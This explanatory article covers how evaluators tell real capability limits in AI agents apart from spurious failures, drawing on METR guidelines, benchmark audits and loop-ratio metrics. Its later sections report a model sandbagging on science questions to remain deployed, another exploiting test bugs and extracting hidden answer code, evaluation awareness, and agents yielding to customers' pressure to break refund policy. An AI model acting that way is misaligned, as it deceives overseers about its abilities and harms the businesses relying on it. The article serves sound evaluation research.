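# Diagnosing capability limits in AI agents from their failure patterns

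## What is a capability limit, and why does a failed task not show one?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act in steps towards a goal. The model itself only produces text. The software, called the scaffold, gives the model instructions, passes its commands to tools such as a web browser or a command line, returns the results, and ends the process at a step limit or a cost cap. People use agents to repair software, analyse data and handle customers' requests, and test them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a way of grading each one. Agents often fail these tasks. Diagnosing a capability limit means using these failures, especially recurring patterns in them, to work out what an agent cannot do, not just what it did not do this time.

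A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and a trajectory is the record of that run. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), each step of a trajectory contains the model's reasoning, the response or action it proposes, the concrete action that follows (such as a file edit or tool call), and the observation the environment returns.

Most benchmarks report only whether the final result passed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, object that this discards the actions, tool calls and reasoning behind the result. A coding agent that fails through a minor syntax error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a project's saved work. You also can't tell from a low score whether the agent lacked the ability or the scaffold was the bottleneck. The trajectory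 contains more information, but it needs careful reading because the cause of a failure can lie many steps before its symptom. Huo and Pan's article describes an agent that misunderstands an instruction at its first step and builds on the misreading until it falls into an infinite loop.

### Five failed installations

Suppose an agent needs version 3 of a software package to analyse a dataset. It runs the install command, and the installer prints a message that it can find no matching version. The agent runs the same command four more times, until it reaches its step limit and the grader records a failure. The message could mean that the machine's copy of Python is too old for version 3, in which case the solution is to request an earlier version of the package. It could also mean that the machine can't reach the server that hosts the packages.

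At least four explanations fit this trajectory. The agent may lack the skill to work out what went wrong from such a message. It may have the skill but, under this prompt, repeat the command instead of using that skill. The server may be down, so that no install command would have worked. Or the agent may usually get past this sort of obstacle and have been unlucky. Language models normally generate text partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different actions. The only way to tell these explanations apart is to change a condition and run the task again. In the table, the old copy of Python is the real obstacle in every row except the one about the server.

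| Explanation | Fresh runs, nothing changed | Fresh runs with a general reminder to read errors and vary the command | Fresh runs with a server known to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks the skill | Fails again | Still fails, perhaps with more varied commands | Still fails |
| It has the skill but does not use it | Mostly fails again | Mostly succeeds | Mostly fails again |
| The server is down | Fails for as long as the outage lasts | Still fails, unless there is a way round the server | Succeeds |
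| The agent was unlucky | Succeeds in a fair share of runs | Succeeds in at least that share | Succeeds in about the same share |

The reminder must not contain the answer. If the evaluator tells the agent to ask for an earlier version and it then succeeds, the agent can carry out a remedy but may not be able to find one. This is still useful to know, because it means any capability gap lies in the diagnosis. Five retries are also not five independent attempts. Each retry starts from a context that already contains the same failed command, so one early mistake could cause all five failures, and only fresh runs can test for bad luck.

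The explanations can also be true together. During a brief outage, a second try is sensible, but a fifth is much less so. Repairing the server would let this agent succeed and hide its habit of retrying. Huo and colleagues allow for such combinations, saying that after a failure a developer may be unable to distinguish between a genuine defect, a sampling artifact, an environmental condition, or an interaction among them.

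Three properties of an agent are easy to confuse. Its capability is what it can do under suitable conditions. Its disposition is what it tends to do under the conditions it happens to be in. Its reliability is how often it succeeds when those conditions stay the same. If a task fails because a server is dead, the failure is not evidence about any of the three. A failure of this kind, which has an easy and general fix, is called a spurious failure.

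*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves models' reasoning, defines reliability using P(q), the probability that a model solves a task q within a given computing budget. It counts a task as practically impossible if P(q) is below a tiny bound ε, and as reliably solvable if P(q) is at least a floor δ. The model solves tasks between these two bounds on some tries and not on others. The floor keeps lucky guesses from counting as capability, and by the same reasoning an unlucky failure should not count as a capability limit. A model with P(q) = 0.6 fails four times in ten, and any one of those failures may look just like the failure of a model for which P(q) is zero.

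For this reason, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis. The item may have failed because of unstable generation, ambiguous wording or an error in extracting the answer. The paper groups test items that share structured conditions into "capability slices" and defines capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over one or more slices. In the installation example, a slice might be thirty tasks in which an install command fails for various reasons. Grouping items this way reduces the influence of chance and occasional faulty items, but it is less effective at ruling out habit. An agent that always retries under a certain prompt would show a consistent weakness across the slice, whether or not it could do better under another prompt.

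### Performance and competence

Linguists and psychologists faced this difficulty long before AI agents existed. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses a distinction introduced by the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states that explain a capacity. Performance is what the system does when prompted to use that knowledge. Performance constraints, such as limited attention or working memory, can prevent a system's behaviour from reflecting what it knows. For example, a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb.

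Firestone gives an example from child psychology. Infants drop favourite toys without seeming to worry that they will fall. This does not show that infants are unaware that unsupported objects fall, because they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, the infants stared measurably longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. In a test that did not require them to use their hands, the infants showed knowledge that their ordinary behaviour had hidden.

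The same method can confirm a limit. Chimpanzees raised near people do not start to speak, but this may only be because their vocal tract is unsuited to speech. So researchers tried to teach a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language in a human household, with instruction like a child's. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because he failed even though he didn't have to speak, Firestone thinks it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. That caution seems right, since the project tested only one animal and one method of teaching.

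Firestone then applies the distinction to image-recognition networks. If a picture shows a cat's outline filled in with elephant skin, most such networks classify it as an elephant, which looks like an inability to use shape. Geirhos and colleagues retrained networks on pictures in which texture no longer gave the category away, and the networks began to classify by shape. On Firestone's reading, they could have used shape all along and lacked only an environment that required it. In a second case, the failure was harder to explain away. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks on visual puzzles. The networks easily learned to judge whether two objects touched or whether one enclosed the other, but stayed at or near chance when they had to judge whether two shapes were the same. Firestone considers possible excuses for this failure (sharper eyesight in one party, a restricted choice of labels,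 a task that suits only people) and finds that none fits. The networks' success on the other puzzles also makes it hard to blame the format of the pictures, the training procedure or the way of answering, because all of these worked there.

### A conditional definition

If a capable model can still fail, a definition of capability has to specify which conditions count. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, begin with a naive test that gives the model one query under one set of conditions and treats success as ability and failure as the lack of it. Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He could get one verdict right by luck, or get several wrong because the light is bad. He could even get a long series right from memory, if he has seen all the vases before with their labels on.

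Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability to do X when it "would reliably succeed at doing X if it 'tried'". In full, a model M is able to do X if and only if there are some background conditions, such as a prompt and sampling settings, under which it is reliably true across queries that if M's output is best explained by its being directed at doing X, then M succeeds at X. "Trying" here does not imply that the model has a will. Harding and Sharadin test for it by behaviour: the output should change when someone alters the query in a way that matters for X, and stay the same when the alteration does not matter. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" is trying to add if it gives a different answer when 23 becomes 24, and still gives 57 when asked for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question gets the original question right but fails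 the test.

The test gives an odd result when applied to the five installations. Suppose an evaluator swapped the error message for one about a full disk, and the agent kept issuing the same install command. Its behaviour would be insensitive to the information that matters for diagnosing the fault. Under Harding and Sharadin's protocol, the evaluator would then discard the run, since it contains no attempt at diagnosis to succeed or fail. Yet an agent that could not interpret error messages might behave the same way. Harding and Sharadin concede that behavioural evidence underdetermines what a model's output is directed at, and they are wary of ability claims where a model "tries" on only a narrow range of queries. The practical lesson is to find conditions under which the agent does respond to the message, and to judge its ability there.

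Because the definition requires only "some" set of conditions, one set in which the model reliably succeeds is enough to establish an ability. Showing that the model lacks the ability would mean showing that no such set exists, and an evaluator can only ever try several. A failed run is one attempt at one query under one set of conditions, which is far from enough. Elicitation, the work of prompting, tooling or training an agent so that it shows what it can do, strengthens the case. A capability limit can therefore be defined as a task demand that the agent fails to meet even with working tools, enough budget, suitable prompting and repeated attempts. These conditions guard against other causes of failure, namely a dead server, a step limit that cut the agent off too soon, an unused skill and bad luck. The definition refers to a demand because a task contains many of them, and failing one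 can keep the agent from reaching another. The agent with the missing package, for example, never got as far as the analysis.

A claim of this kind also has to specify which system has the limit. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core mathematical function and count the scaffold among the background conditions, whereas an agent includes its scaffold. If the scaffold cut off long error messages before the model received them, the agent would have a limit that the model did not. Their rule of thumb is that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations belongs to the thing under evaluation. They do not count training as a background condition, because they consider a retrained model a different model, and retraining that takes very little computing is only indirect evidence about the original. By that standard, the networks that learned to classify by shape are weaker evidence than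 Firestone suggests about the first networks' ability to do what they were not trained for.

Harding and Sharadin raise a hard case for the conditional approach themselves. If safety training were so effective that no prompt could get a model to try to write hate speech, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. They point to an amendment from the philosophical literature, on which a model has an ability only if some action is practically available to it that would typically lead to success if it tried that action. At the extreme, then, there is no sharp line between an agent's dispositions and its capabilities. A habit that survives every serious attempt at elicitation counts as a limit under the definition above, whatever its cause, while one that a single line of prompting can change does not.

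### What a consistent error adds

Diagnosing a mind's procedures from its mistakes owes much to research on schoolchildren. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton published a study of errors in skills such as multi-column subtraction. They found, as VanLehn summarizes in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, that students had a surprisingly large variety of "bugs", small, local misconceptions that cause systematic errors. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) calls a child's errors systematic if some procedure produces the child's wrong answers, and defines a bug as a precisely specified faulty variation of the correct procedure.

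One common bug, which Education Week (1999) describes, is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, even when the smaller digit is on top. For 534 − 278, a child with this bug computes 8 − 4 = 4 in the units column instead of borrowing, then 7 − 3 = 4 in the tens and 5 − 2 = 3 in the hundreds. The child writes 344, but the right answer is 256. If this bug explains the child's error, the child should also write 554 for 802 − 356, where the right answer is 446. The child should get 769 − 245 = 524 right, because no column needs borrowing.

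A child who guesses, hurries, or has never learned to subtract could also score one out of three, but very little except the bug would explain all three answers together. Both wrong answers are wrong in all three digits. If wrong digits fell at random among the nine possibilities in each place, the chance of all six matching the prediction would be one in 9⁶, or about one in 530,000. Real slips are not so evenly spread, but the example shows why Brown and VanLehn could require a bug to reproduce a child's answers to an entire test, digit for digit, before they say the child has it. The diagnosis also shows that this child knows the number facts and works through the columns properly, and has trouble only with borrowing.

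But consistent errors alone do not prove an inability. Another bug in the catalogue is borrowing in every column, whether or not it is needed. Brown and VanLehn report Young and O'Shea's suggestion that a child might pick this up from a series of examples in which borrowing was always necessary. That child can borrow but has a false belief about when to do it. In Brown and VanLehn's own theory, a pupil who lacks part of a procedure reaches an impasse, a point where the next step seems impossible to carry out, and improvises a repair in order to continue. The written error may therefore come from the repair and not directly show which part of the procedure the pupil lacks.

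An earlier report shows what a teacher can miss by looking only at results. In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) describe a boy whose teacher thought for much of a school year that his arithmetic was random, as did the researchers at first. The clue was the number of ones in his answers. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other. Given a word problem about a family's car journey, he correctly decided to add 2975 and 1828, but got 3191 instead of 4803. He did the sum on scratch paper, which, like an agent's trajectory, held the evidence that he had understood the problem. The teacher saw only the wrong answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

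Even so, *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reported that computer programs for diagnosing subtraction errors could not diagnose about half of the children they analysed, although the correct procedure for subtraction is fully known and each answer is only a few digits long.

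## Which failures say nothing about ability?

When a server is down, no agent could have passed, so the evaluator can easily set the failure aside. Failures are harder to classify when the agent made a mistake that a small fix might have prevented. In 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published guidelines for sorting such cases. METR wants the score to reflect what a model could do with better tools and a plausible amount of extra training, because other people may improve the model after the test. For instance, a thief could retrain a stolen copy, and users of a popular model may try many ways to get more out of it.

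### Spurious, real and tradeoff

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators do some basic elicitation and then sort the remaining failures into three classes. Spurious failures have an easy, general remedy, such as a bug fix, a little training data or some work on the scaffold. Real failures have no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether more elicitation would help. Tradeoffs have an easy fix for the task at hand, but the fix could hurt performance on other tasks. One of METR's examples is an agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget. Telling it to hurry might fix that run but cause careless mistakes on other tasks.

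A real failure in this sense may not reflect a capability limit. METR's list of possible causes includes a scaffold that is too simple, where the right tool would take a lot of work to find or build but the model might do well with it.

Bugs always count as spurious, whether they are in the agent's software, the task or the machines that run it. METR gives three tests for whether a failure caused by the agent's own habits is also spurious. First, an attentive person who can follow complex instructions, but has no expertise in the subject, should be able to spot the mistake and correct it. Second, evaluators should be able to train GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, to identify examples with high accuracy. Third, the failure should recur, mostly in the same direction, as when an agent always takes its tasks to be easier than they are. If an agent sometimes overestimates and sometimes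 underestimates how much of its budget an approach will use, METR counts the failure as real.

The thinking seems to be that a steady bias needs only one correction, whereas scattered errors suggest that the model can't make the judgement at all. This is reasonable but not a safe general rule, because the child with the subtraction bug makes consistent errors and may still not know how to borrow.

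| Class | Some patterns that METR lists under it | What evaluators do on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Fixations and repetitive behaviour; giving up on the task with plenty of budget left; refusals | Fix the fault and rerun, patch the run and continue, or count it as a pass |
| Tradeoff | Giving up on an approach too easily; pursuing an unpromising approach for too long | Either treat it as spurious, or let it stand after trying to fix it on practice tasks |
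| Real | Forgetting the goal; struggling to use earlier information; lacking specialist knowledge | Let it stand after trying to fix it on practice tasks |

If an agent gives up on a whole task with most of its budget unspent, the failure is spurious, because "keep going" is good advice for almost any task. Giving up on just one approach is a tradeoff, because no single rule about how long to persist suits every task. An agent that learns to persist more will also persist with approaches that don't work.

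The practice tasks form a development set, separate from the test set that produces the score. Evaluators work through the development set until they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important types if new ones keep emerging. Then they run the agent on the test set and read every run that scored below the maximum. They must summarize what went wrong in each run they count as a failure, so that a third party can check the classification against the transcript.

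The failure of the agent that ran the same install command five times is hard to classify. It fits METR's entry for an agent that frequently selects the same unhelpful action, and a reader with no expertise would notice the repetition. But if the agent can't interpret the error message, stopping the repetition would only reveal a real failure. Calling a failure spurious therefore means predicting that the agent would succeed after a repair, and testing that prediction requires a rerun.

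METR based the classes on its experience of which failures had seemed easier to fix. It acknowledged that it had not yet run a full evaluation with this method or confirmed by experiment that the types are natural clusters or behave as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

There is now some reason to doubt METR's listing of repetition as a spurious failure. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), a paper on how agents use evidence about what a project really requires, sorts 100 failed runs by twelve models. Of the 18 runs by small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, 14 ended in "behavioural collapse": the agent looped on identical calls, or re-read material until it had filled its context, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Among the larger models, only 12% of runs collapsed, and in more varied ways.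 The paper interprets the small models' near-zero scores as a capability floor, whereas METR's list would class the same loops as spurious. Both could be right about different models, since a line of prompting that ends a loop in a strong model may do nothing for a weak one. An evaluator can't tell from a count of loops which case applies.

### When half the failures look fixable

In August 2024, METR applied its scheme to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, running it with a simple scaffold on 77 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity. Trained annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classed 78 of these mistakes (51%) as spurious, 68 (45%) as real and 6 (4%) as tradeoffs. The most common type was bad reasoning (28%), followed by flawed plans (16%). In another 12%, the agent submitted an answer far too early. On one of the easiest tasks,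 finding the word behind a scrambled code, the agent wrote a search program, ran it once and submitted "fence", apparently at random.

METR then tried to repair one kind of mistake, in which the agent jumps to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning does not support. It chose ten failed runs across five tasks and rewound each to the point of failure. There it had the model generate several next actions, kept the first one without the mistake, and let the run continue, stepping in again whenever the mistake came back. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. This supports the idea that some of these failures were spurious, but the evidence would be stronger with a comparison in which METR rewound the same runs and resampled without screening the actions, because some of those would probably have succeeded by luck.

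In three of the six runs that still failed, the agent repeated the same action or a slight variation on it until it reached its limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Annotators had attributed each run's failure to one mistake, but in these six runs that mistake was not the only obstacle to success. Finding a spurious mistake in a log therefore doesn't show that the agent would have passed without it.

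A similar problem kept METR from reaching a firm conclusion in September 2024, when it evaluated OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, early examples of models that reason at length before they answer. The models did no better than the best public model METR had already tested, but METR "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". The runs showed strong reasoning and planning, and a small amount of work on the scaffold had produced substantial gains. Even after that work, a high proportion of the remaining failures looked fixable. When so many failures may be fixable, a score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. To set an upper bound, evaluators need to be fairly sure that most of the failures would persist after further work.

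The label "spurious" was also looser in practice than in the guidelines. In an online discussion of the o1 results, a METR researcher wrote that the criteria were rather broad, and estimated from experiments with earlier models that a small effort could fix about half of the issues METR called spurious. If this rate held for GPT-4o, about 39 of its 152 failures had an easy fix, which is roughly a quarter, compared with the half or so that METR labeled spurious.

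### Low scores that come from the test

Some failures have causes outside the model. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs from public benchmarks and collected ways a score can understate an agent's ability. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, raised performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% just by installing Python packages that the default scaffold lacked. The research group Epoch AI found that a better scaffold could improve a leading model's performance by up to 20% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs in real software projects.

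Flaws in an evaluation can also make an agent look less capable than it is. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks that METR uses, led to a 16% underestimate for the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. In another evaluation, the benchmark's prompt called for the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much as possible. Tests that use the live web also go out of date. More than half of the tasks in Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, changed in some way within a year.

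In many evaluations, errors in using tools account for more than half of the failed tasks, but these errors are not necessarily all spurious. An error is spurious if the tool was broken or the scaffold described it wrongly. But an agent can also write a bad command for a tool that works, and that may be exactly what the benchmark should detect.

Kirgis and colleagues did a detailed case study of τ-bench Airline, which the company Sierra built to test customer service agents. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow a written airline policy. They scored 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 tasks using pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all five runs.

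The researchers first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and that stronger agents failed relatively more often than weaker ones. The second pattern is a good clue that the answer key is wrong, because a capable agent that applies the policy correctly will keep failing to match it. They then had two language models judge the failed runs using the prompt, the log, the agent's submission and the expected answer, but not the grader's verdict. A judge could blame the benchmark only if it found that the agent had complied with the policy and reasonably done what the customer asked, and that a flaw in the task best explained the failure. If the agent had clearly broken a written rule, the judge could not blame the benchmark, even if the task was faulty. Finally, the researchers checked every task by hand.

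A review found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation the policy did not allow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, including one that never specified which reservation the customer wanted to cancel. The remaining eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one of them, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

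Removing the flawed tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. Of the original 50 tasks, 20.8% is 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% of the remaining 25 is 10, so the average agent consistently passed ten of the sound tasks and almost none of the flawed ones. The score rose because the number of tasks halved while the number of passes hardly changed. Kirgis and colleagues describe this as capability that the original benchmark had masked. That is fair as a criticism of the 20.8%, but the new figure does not show how agents would do on the other 25 tasks if someone repaired them. The agents also fell short of five successes out of five on an average of 60% of the sound tasks, and flawed tasks do not explain those failures.

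Some of those failures matter a good deal. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade, even though the two have roughly equal pass^5 scores.

Broken tasks distort strict measures of reliability, such as pass^5, the most. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as one reason for not reporting the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time. If two in every hundred tasks are impossible to pass, even a perfect agent can't reach 99%.

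### Rescoring, and the risk of excusing too much

An agent's score depends on how evaluators treat spurious failures once they have identified them. Suppose an agent attempts 40 tasks once each, passing 10 and failing 30, and a reviewer judges 12 of the failures to be spurious.

| Treatment of the 12 spurious failures | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as failures | 10 of 40 | 25% |
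| Exclude them | 10 of 28 | 36% |
| Fix the fault and rerun; suppose 5 of the 12 pass | 15 of 40 | 38% |
| Count them all as passes | 22 of 40 | 55% |

Excluding the 12 tasks amounts to assuming that the agent would have passed them at the same rate as the other 28, or about four of them. Counting all 12 as passes assumes that nothing else would have gone wrong. METR's guidelines permit this, and it makes sense if the worst mistake would be to underestimate a dangerous model, but the GPT-4o patching experiment suggests that it is generous. The rerun in the table uses that experiment's success rate of four in ten. Ten runs with a single kind of mistake are too few to establish a general rate, so the 38% only illustrates how far a rerun might fall below 55%.

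The reviewer may also be wrong about the 12. If four of them were really failures of ability, only eight should count as passes, and the most generous score falls from 55% to 45%. METR acknowledges that its method may overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious. It may also underestimate a model if they count spurious failures as real, or if an easily fixed limitation never shows up as a specific failure they could correct.

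Reviewers can easily excuse too many failures, because a mistake often looks avoidable to someone who knows the answer. The judges in the τ-bench study seem to have done this. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks as flawed, but Kirgis and colleagues confirmed only 23 of these by hand, so it would have excused failures on 12 sound tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, of which they confirmed 24, so it would have excused failures on 9. Together, the two models found nearly all of the flawed tasks. Human reviewers also disagreed on some tasks, as only 20 of the 24 that a team at Amazon had separately flagged were on Kirgis and colleagues' list.

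METR's guidelines mainly address the incentive to understate a model's ability. A developer that wants its model to look safe benefits from a low score, so METR says that evaluators must not use exclusions and reruns to lower the total, and it treats a significant drop after such changes as evidence of gaming. This rule does not stop a company that is selling an agent, and so wants a high score, from explaining away failures.

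Reviewers who read only the failed runs can only correct the score upward, even though passes can be spurious too. METR sets a stricter condition for removing suspicious successes, saying that evaluators should alter and rerun the task only if there is a clear bug, or if people retest it and find it significantly easier than they had thought.

Spurious successes became a serious problem in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the human working time required for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more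 than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative, and the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

METR normally marks cheating as failure, and it would make little sense to reward it. But we learn little about an agent's ability from such a failure, because an agent that copies the answer doesn't show whether it could have found it honestly.

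### Refusals and budgets

An agent that declines a task also gives no evidence of whether it could have done it. METR counts ethical refusals as spurious because a small amount of extra training is likely to remove them. It treats mistaken refusals the same way, such as when a model with a working browser replies that language models can't use the internet. Kirgis and colleagues describe a cybersecurity evaluation in which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found that refusals had made models look less capable than they were. These included hard refusals, where the model abruptly ended the evaluation, and soft refusals, where it stopped engaging with the task.

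A soft refusal can look like giving up. If an agent tends to quit early on sensitive tasks, it would help to test it on harmless tasks that need the same technical skills. If it persists on those, that would suggest it was refusing the sensitive ones. If it quits those too, it might lack the skills or tend to give up in general. A business that wants to use the agent may not care about the difference, since the work doesn't get done either way.

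Failures caused by budget limits can be equally ambiguous. Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis of cybersecurity evaluations in which performance rose log-linearly with the number of tokens, up to 50 million, so each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the score. An evaluation with a much smaller limit would have recorded failures that more tokens could have turned into passes. Such a limit makes the result misleading if the claim is about what a model can do in general. But if the claim is about one model with one scaffold and one budget, the limit is part of what the evaluator is measuring, although the result may be a poor guide to real use with a larger budget.

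More budget doesn't help every agent. In METR's 2024 tests, GPT-4o agents were often far cheaper than people on the tasks they completed, but they improved less than people did when given a larger budget. The final steps of a run can suggest whether a higher limit is worth trying. More tokens might have helped an agent that was still narrowing down a fault when it ran out, but probably not one that had spent the last hundred steps repeating a command.

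### Deliberate underperformance and recognition of tests

A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found instances in its tests where OpenAI's o3 deliberately underperformed on science questions so that it would remain in deployment. This was evident from the model's written reasoning. Without such a record, sandbagging is much harder to detect than a refusal or a missing package, because the usual checks rely on the agent trying. A model that fails deliberately can do so in every fresh run, even with good tools and plenty of budget, and such consistent failure would otherwise be evidence of a capability limit.

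METR's guidelines suggest testing whether an evaluation would catch hidden ability by running the whole evaluation on a "password-locked" model. Researchers train this model to behave as if it were less capable unless it receives a particular password. If the elicitation is thorough enough, the model should score the same as it would have without the lock. METR describes this test as an ideal and not a firm requirement. The test also covers only concealment that researchers have built in, and the abilities of a model that adapts its behaviour to the test might be harder to elicit.

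Such adaptation is more plausible when a model can recognise that it is being tested, which evaluators call evaluation awareness. METR observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both whether models can distinguish tests from real deployment and how prone they are to do so. A model could be able to recognise tests but seldom write down its suspicions, so a log that never mentions a test is weak evidence that the model took the task for real work.

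A model that recognises a test won't necessarily score lower. It could work harder, or cheat, which raises the score if nobody notices. It could also misjudge the situation. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, according to the news site Forkast, a model tried to game the evaluation but in about 70% of samples was completely wrong about what behaviour the test was measuring. Evaluators therefore can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed amount to the score, because they don't know whether awareness raised or lowered it.

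Uncertainty about whether a model tried weakens claims of inability more than claims of ability, because it arises only when the model fails. By 2026, evaluators were supporting claims of inability partly with evidence from outside the test. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it based its upper bound on experience with earlier systems and on the trend in time horizons. In a progress report that summer, METR (2025) wrote that OpenAI's answers to a checklist of assurances had also made it more confident that measured capabilities were not misleading. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6's risks and wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of capability.

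This kind of evidence helps to bound a model's overall ability, but it is of little use for a narrow question such as whether an agent can diagnose a failed installation. Deliberate underperformance seems unlikely there anyway, because the model has no obvious reason to hide the skill. That explanation deserves more weight in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a high score could lead a developer to restrict the model or withhold it from release.

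## How is repetition after failure measured, and how common is it?

An evaluator needs a rule for what counts as a repetition before measuring how often agents repeat a failed action. Some published rules compare the agent's commands, while others check whether the environment has returned to an earlier state. In a looser approach, a reader judges whether the agent is still failing to fix the same problem. The same run can count as a loop under one rule but not another, so a repetition rate means little unless the rule is reported with it.

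### The loop ratio

*TIDE* (2026), a framework for diagnosing agents from their trajectories, treats a run as a path through the states of an environment. In a grid game, for example, the state is the layout of the board, including the player's position. A cycle is a stretch of the path that starts and ends in the same state and visits no state twice in between. The shortest cycle is a single action that changes nothing. A loop is a cycle that repeats the one just before it, with the same states and actions. The loop ratio is the fraction of all actions that are in loops.

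Suppose an agent takes ten actions in such a game. The first six each bring it to a new square. On the seventh it tries to move right, hits a wall and stays where it is, and it does the same on the last three. Each collision is a one-action cycle. Each of the last three actions repeats the cycle before it, so three of the ten are loop actions, a loop ratio of 30%. The seventh doesn't count because no identical cycle came before it. Excluding it is reasonable, since the agent may not have known that the move would fail.

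Because the ratio counts only exact repetition, it can miss an agent that is stuck. If an agent in a corner alternated between moving right and moving up, both into walls, no cycle would match the one before it, and the ratio would be zero however long this went on. TIDE's formula does count walking back and forth between two open squares, but its printed algorithm, followed line by line, appears not to.

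TIDE reports loop ratios for 17 models in five text environments: BlocksWorld (stacking blocks), FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes), Sudoku, AlfWorld (household chores) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The table shows some of these ratios as percentages. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns during training.

| Model | FrozenLake | Sudoku | BlocksWorld | WebShop | AlfWorld |
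|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63.3 | 15.7 | 51.0 | 17.5 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 32.0 | 22.5 | 15.8 | 36.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 37.7 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4 | 14.7 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.5 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

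Larger models usually loop less. TIDE includes four pairs of a smaller and a larger model from the same family, and the larger model had the lower loop ratio in 17 of the 20 comparisons across five environments. Two of the three exceptions are in FrozenLake, where the ratio rose with size for Qwen3 Instruct and Llama. Only 18 of the 85 combinations of model and environment have a ratio above 10%, and Mistral 7B accounts for five of them, so TIDE's description of high loop ratios as typical of most of the agents seems too strong.

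A model that loops more can also solve more tasks. When the 4B Qwen3 model reasoned at length before acting in BlocksWorld, it solved 77% of the tasks with a loop ratio of 28.5%. Without the long reasoning, it solved 40% with a loop ratio of 15.8%. One possible reason is that TIDE adds up the actions from all runs before dividing, which gives long runs more weight. If 75 runs succeed in eight moves each and 25 get stuck for 20 moves each, the stuck runs supply nearly half of all the actions. A model can also loop rarely and still do poorly, because an agent can fail by making a new mistake at every step. Llama 3.1 8B looped in only 5.4% of its FrozenLake actions but solved just 12% of the tasks.

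TIDE relates loops to efficiency, which it measures with AUV ("area under variation"). AUV is the average height of the curve of P_t, the share of tasks that the agent has solved within t steps, over a budget of T steps: AUV = (1/T) × Σ (P_t + P_{t+1})/2, summed from t = 0 to T − 1. For example, suppose two agents both solve 80% of their tasks within a budget of 20 steps. If one solves them all on the fifth step and the other on the fifteenth, their AUVs are 62% and 22%.

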